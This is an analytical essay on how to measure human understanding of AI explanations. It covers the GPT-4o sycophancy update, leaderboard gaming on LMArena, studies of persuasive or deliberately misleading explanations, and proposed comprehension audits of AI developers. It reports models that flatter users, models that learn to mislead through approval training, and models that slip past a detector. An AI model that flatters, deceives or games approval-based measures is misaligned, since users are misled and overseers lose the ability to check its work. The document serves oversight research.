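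The confidence interval for the lowest estimate in the table extends up to 0.07. Because the exam averages are so noisy, the true correlation between ratings and what teachers contribute could still be perhaps 0.2 or 0.3. The meta-analysis therefore gives good grounds for rejecting Cohen's 0.43, but it can't rule out a weak relationship. The Air Force result of 0.36 for the current course isn't far from that range.

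### In defense of ratings

Some of the strongest defenses of student ratings come from the IDEA Center, which develops rating forms for universities. Benton and Ryalls (2016) argue that students are worth asking because they see a teacher at work all term, while a colleague or administrator usually visits once. They also point out that students' ratings agree with those of trained observers and that one bad set of ratings proves little. They recommend collecting ratings from at least six to eight classes before judging anyone's teaching.

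Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of a class that happens to rate a teacher low, but not of a preference that students everywhere share, such as wanting less work.

Benton and Ryalls deny that students have this preference. They cite research on nearly 500,000 classes, a much larger sample than the academies provide, in which instructors got higher ratings when students said they had been challenged and held to high standards. But the same students rated the instructor and described the course, and those who like a teacher may call her course challenging when others would call it difficult. At the Naval Academy, instructors with high difficulty ratings tended to have low overall ratings.

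Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, criticize Carrell and West for asserting, without citing evidence, that professors can inflate grades or cut content to get better ratings. The criticism is fair, because Carrell and West compare professors and don't show that any of them changed their teaching to please students. But it doesn't affect the finding about which professors' students did well later.

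Benton and Li also describe a study suggesting that students can report something about what they have learned when the form asks about it specifically. Students rated their progress on twelve learning objectives, only two of which were relevant to the course. Those who reported more progress on the relevant objectives tended to score higher on four of five exams, while ratings on the other objectives had almost no relationship with exam scores. However, the study compared students within one course, so it doesn't show that such questions would identify the better teacher.

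### Rewarding teachers for test scores

Schools often judge teachers by their students' test scores instead. Teachers can't raise scores as easily by being likeable, but they can raise them by preparing students for one particular test. The education researcher Daniel Koretz calls the result score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than students' knowledge of the subject. He looks for it by comparing scores on a test that has consequences for schools with scores on another test of the same subject that doesn't.

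In 1991, Koretz and colleagues reported on a large American school district that had replaced one standardized test with another. Third graders' math scores dropped by about half a school year in the first year, then returned to their earlier level over the next few years. When the researchers gave students the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, scores were about half a school year lower than before. The students had become better at the new test without becoming better at math in general.

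In another example, Kentucky began in the early 1990s to reward and penalize schools according to a new state test. Within two years, fourth graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. On a national reading test that had no consequences for schools, they didn't rise.

Some of Kentucky's gain may be real, since no two tests cover exactly the same material and its schools could have taught something valuable that the national test left out. But it's hard to believe that students could improve so much in reading in two years and show no improvement on another reading test.

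These records come closer than the university studies to showing what happens when people optimize a proxy, because they follow scores over time after the stakes change. The economists Barlevy and Neal, whose work Carrell and West mention, propose writing entirely new questions for every test on which teachers' pay depends. The records also support this precaution. It prevents teachers from coaching students on last year's questions, though they can still concentrate on the kinds of question the test usually includes.

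### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots also explain things to many people, and their developers can collect ratings from those users every day. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

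OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later said this was the wrong decision.

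The trial with users was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also seem happy with a flattering model in a trial. The testers' impressions were less precise but more useful here, because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to please those testers.

OpenAI's updated model was a real product with an enormous number of users, whereas Williams and colleagues trained their experimental model on simulated users' feedback. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. We also don't know whether users understood less after talking to the updated model, because no one tested this.

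### Voting for the better answer

Developers also compete on public leaderboards. The best known began as Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question and vote on which of two unnamed models answered better. The site turns the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that reward models use.

Voters may prefer an answer for its presentation. In 2024, the site's operators estimated how much votes depended on an answer's length and on its use of headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After they corrected for all of these, GPT-4o mini and some other small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, while models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up.

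When a longer answer wins because it explains more, the correction can remove some of the credit it deserves. The correction also can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't count, such as flattery or a confident tone, and it doesn't measure whether an answer is misleading.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The publicly downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the two versions differed, and it changed its rules.

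Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was more general. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including how much private testing distorted the ranking.

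Collecting new votes for the chosen version would correct for luck, just as new questions do for a quiz. But new votes wouldn't help if the company had tuned that version to win votes, because the new voters would like the same things as the old ones. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell whether the answer they prefer is right. The site records which answer they chose but doesn't test what they learned from it.

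## Which measures hold up against persuasion

A developer can also raise proxies other than votes without helping anyone understand. The table lists the easiest way to do this for each of the four main proxies, and the safeguard that makes it harder. The last column shows whether anyone has tried the safeguard on explanations written, selected or trained to raise a score.

| Proxy | Cheapest way to raise it | Safeguard | Cost | Tested against an optimizing explainer? |
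|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported understanding | Write smooth, confident text | Compare with a placebo explanation, and test what people can do | An extra group of people, and a test with known answers | Barely: only with AI readers, and explanations from a setup chosen for its high ratings |
| Quiz score | Teach the answers | Ask new questions, without the explanation or the AI at hand | Writing new questions every time | Yes for teachers, whose students' gains shrank or vanished on a second test. Not for AI |
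| Prediction of the system's outputs | Reveal the output, or state a false rule that fits the usual cases | Choose altered cases after the explanation is finished | Running the system on new cases | A little: with six law students, and with AI readers |
| Judge rating | Hide errors where the judge can't check | Use known answers on a sample, and score right and wrong answers separately | Finding or building cases with known answers | Yes in training experiments with AI judges. Hardly at all with people |

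### Accepting answers and telling them apart

Suppose a loan officer accepts 90% of the AI's right verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, she accepts 88 verdicts in every 100 and catches three of the AI's ten mistakes. Her colleague also accepts 90% of the right verdicts but only 20% of the wrong ones, so he accepts 83 in 100 and catches eight of the mistakes. The bank might mistake her higher acceptance rate for a sign that its explanations are working.

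A simple measure of *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Hers is 20 points and his is 70. Someone who accepts everything or decides by coin toss scores 0. If a more persuasive explanation led the first officer to accept every verdict, her approval rate would rise to 100% and her accuracy from 84% to 90%, but her discrimination would fall to 0.

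To measure discrimination, a trial needs enough cases where the AI's advice is wrong. With 20 typical cases from this system, each officer would see only about two mistakes, so researchers usually include more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight hard questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants, 25 in each of five groups, had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves. They earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

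| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support this. The full reasoning helped equally, because it raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. The groups are also too small to rank the explanations. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so even the largest difference between groups, 15 points, has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

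People's ratings didn't match their judgments. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, the highest rate, and the AI's full reasoning 57% of the time, the lowest. But a second model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, without access to how the first model reached its answer.

Adding wrong advice makes a trial less realistic. People who notice that the AI is often wrong may become warier than they would be at work, so their acceptance rates in the trial may not match those on the job. The bank also can't give officers wrong advice about current applicants, so it would have to use old applications whose outcomes it knows.

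### Ruling out empty text

A placebo arm can show whether people rate a system higher because of the content of its explanations. In the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues, people were equally satisfied with real and placebo explanations but made smaller errors after real ones. The same group found this pattern earlier with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). People given placebo explanations did well during practice, when the AI was still helping, but scored lower on later puzzles than those given real ones.

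*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with AI models as the readers. The explanations described forecasts of a household's electricity use, and the researchers chose the setup that produced them partly because it scored well on clarity and plausibility. The explanations made the readers more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks, and the placebo comparison suggested that any text would have raised their confidence. When the researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal data, readers with explanations seemed worse at noticing that its forecasts were unreliable. These results may not hold for people, but they show that selecting for well-rated text can produce useless text.

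An explainer that is trying to persuade can easily beat a placebo. If officers rate an explanation above a placebo, the explanation may be more informative or only more convincing. The comparison is much more useful when it measures something officers do, such as catching mistakes.

### Keeping the test away from the explainer

An explainer that knows the bank's ten quiz questions can just supply the answers. If the bank instead draws ten questions from a list of 200 after the explanation is finished, an explanation with room for ten answers will on average cover only one in twenty of the questions drawn.

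This works less well if the bank trains the explainer over many rounds, because the explainer can learn which kinds of question tend to come up. The bank could then add new kinds from time to time, or let officers ask their own questions. Similarly, Pres and colleagues had another model read the trained model's stated rules and write new requests to check them.

People should also take the test without the explainer. Otherwise a high score may show only that they had help, as the Turkish students' practice scores did. But an officer who will always have the explanation in front of her may not need to manage without it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues more generally that what counts as adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what it is about and what it is for. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who oversee AI systems should be tested unaided,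 because they must be able to reason when the AI's help is missing, late or in dispute.

Testing people after a delay shows whether they have retained anything. Shymanski and colleagues tested people right after practice, so their study didn't measure retention. The best evidence for waiting comes from universities, where judging teachers by their students' results in later courses led to different conclusions than judging them by exams at the end of the course. While they wait for the test, however, people drop out of the study or learn the material elsewhere. A developer also can't wait a month for every reward during training, so a delayed test is more practical as an occasional check.

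### Known answers and deliberate deception

Having known answers for a sample of cases can protect a score from persuasion even during training, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts, as long as the explainer can't tell which cases those are.

The bank can also test its measure by having a model defend wrong verdicts as convincingly as possible, then scoring those explanations in the usual way. If they score as well as honest explanations of right verdicts, the measure offers no protection against persuasion.

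Reported trust held up poorly in a similar test. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people right answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with explanations designed to keep their trust. People reported nearly the same trust in both. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, which may help explain why the exaggerated language in Marusich and colleagues' trial had so little effect. But the study by Fan and colleagues mainly measured reported trust, which is only loosely related to whether people follow advice.

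An easy way to test a measure is to prompt a model to mislead. A measure that passes this test may still fail against a model that learned to mislead through training on approval, as Wen and colleagues' detector did, so failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it.

### Comprehension audits

An organization could test whether the people responsible for a system understand it, instead of testing explanations on readers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The employees who approve this code may know it mainly from what an AI tells them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose requiring AI developers to regularly explain their own work to independent auditors.

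The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code and records. They would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. They would then call the team to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes on short notice. The team could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze the work or answer questions. The auditors would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and would follow up on the answers.

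At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important part of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

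If a team fails, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit would lose its permission to release, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software runs many experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, but the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails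 because nobody on it knows whether this has ever happened.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's work. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 10% and *n* = 22, the chance that every audited contribution passes is 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the auditors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. This matches the figure Bodkin and colleagues give. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance.

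The calculation assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they recognize only half of the teams that don't understand their work, the share of audits that find a failure falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of finding at least one in 22 audits drops to 68%. If auditors instead wrongly fail one competent team in twenty, the chance of at least one failure in 22 audits is also 68%, even when every team understands its work. A single failure would then be a reason to look more closely, but poor evidence of a general problem.

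Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors.

### Less comment on more code

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organizations that develop AI to show that human attention is already being spread more thinly. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end. At least 17% of submitted changes showed traces of AI, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace.

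Another person still reviewed about 80% of the accepted changes that showed no signs of AI, the same share as before. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without signs of AI, and to 36% for changes with them. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submitted in bulk, often through automation.

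Reviewers may not be doing less work overall. If contributors write almost three times as much code and reviewers write about half as many comments per line, the total number of comments has risen somewhat, so reviewers seem to be spreading similar effort over much more code. Part of the drop in comments per line may also come from cleaner code, or from long machine-generated files that need no comment, which the researchers did not exclude. A comment shows that somebody paid attention, but a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive and would use such figures to decide which teams to audit, not to grade them.

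### Putting understanding into safety decisions

Audits would test the people who build a system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the person who decides whether to deploy it. That person usually relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now that an AI can write one, a safety case may be coherent even if nobody understands the system. Osano makes the same complaint about students' coursework.

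The proposal would have the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement. In it she claims to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why she is choosing between these options. She backs up each claim by showing that she can reason about the subject, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. These requirements resemble Speith and colleagues' account of understanding as a set of abilities.

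Nobody can master every part of a complex safety case, so she also records what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. Not knowing how a safety test works, for example, need not matter if she relies only on its result and has good reason to trust the people who ran it. If her decision depends on an assumption she can't assess, she has to resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else's judgment, or decline to decide.

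A statement like this is still a self-report, and an AI could write it for her, so Barrett and colleagues propose adding tests. She might defend the safety case without AI help, or respond to a plausible but logically flawed argument from an AI. The second test is a small trial in which the advice is wrong and the correct answer is known.

Four people spent twelve weeks trying the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI to write its code. They found that writing the statements forced them to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety analysis themselves. They devised tests for every part of the statement, but nobody took them. The exercise gives some evidence that the method makes people think, but none that it distinguishes decision-makers who understand from those who don't.

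Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for each job, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person below it can still approve what an AI produces but can no longer check it, reconstruct the reasoning or recognize when to stop. They suggest unaided checks suited to each field. Programmers would diagnose a planted bug, doctors would review patient records containing deliberate errors, and students would solve unfamiliar problems. Organizations would also hold regular drills with the AI switched off.

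They don't give a pass mark for any job, and they argue for the threshold without testing it. They claim that oversight tends to fail suddenly once understanding drops far enough. This could be true of emergencies, when someone either can or can't work out what went wrong, but understanding might also decline gradually and cause a few more missed errors each year.

Lin and colleagues also describe how such checks can become a formality. If an AI system asks an officer to state her reasons before every decision, she will soon type the same sentence each time, especially if her bank rewards speed. They recommend asking less often, making the questions specific to the case, and giving people credit for the time they spend checking.

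Measuring understanding may become a legal matter, because the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems, including systems for credit scoring, be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check this. An auditor could go through a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has had training, which takes little effort but doesn't show that the training worked. Or researchers could plant errors and see whether overseers catch them, which is more direct but requires specialists and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and running a trial when its results are unclear.

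### Could someone talk their way through an audit?

An auditor's grade is a judge rating, so an explanation may earn a high grade by impressing the auditor. A company that must pass an audit before it can release a product has a strong reason to find out what impresses auditors.

Auditors have an advantage over most of the judges in earlier experiments because they can look at the work. The fictional team lead failed because an auditor could compare his answer with the code. Such comparisons protect against false statements about what the code does, but they help less with questions about why the team chose a design, since a good speaker can invent a sensible reason afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors look for records from the time of the decision and count missing records against the team.

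A lack of understanding is also hard to distinguish from a mistake. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. He admits that he can't justify leaving out the first. He passes because he can explain what he did and Bodkin and colleagues count his error as one of scientific judgment. Another auditor might reasonably say that he doesn't understand what the second test showed. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time, but they can agree because the same confident manner impressed them both.

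Oral exams may reward people who speak well. Bodkin and colleagues reply that auditors should make allowances for anxiety, disability and language, give people time, and repeat answers back to make sure they understood correctly. This should help people who have trouble expressing what they know. It does less to catch people who sound as if they understand more than they do, and they are the greater risk here. Follow-up questions are the main defense against them.

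People can also prepare for the audit. The proposal tries to limit this with short notice and unpredictable questions, and it forbids punishing individuals for failing, which gives them less reason to cheat. But the company would still lose time and money if a release had to wait. It could have an AI brief its staff on every piece of work and improve the briefings according to who passes. The company would be gaming the audit if the briefings taught people only what auditors tend to ask, but the audit would have done some good if they taught people enough to answer any follow-up question, even if that understanding came after the approval.

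Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the strongest protection would be mandatory audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose.

They also acknowledge that nobody has tried a comprehension audit and that their grading rules need work. Their pilot would measure cost, scheduling and agreement between auditors, and it couldn't halt a release. If it found few gaps, they say, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed gaps in the staff's understanding.

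To help distinguish understanding from good briefing, the organizers could include some people who had no part in the work. These people would get an AI-written briefing on it but wouldn't be allowed to read the code, and the auditors wouldn't know who they were. If they passed about as often as the people who had done the work, the grades would mostly reflect how well someone had been briefed.
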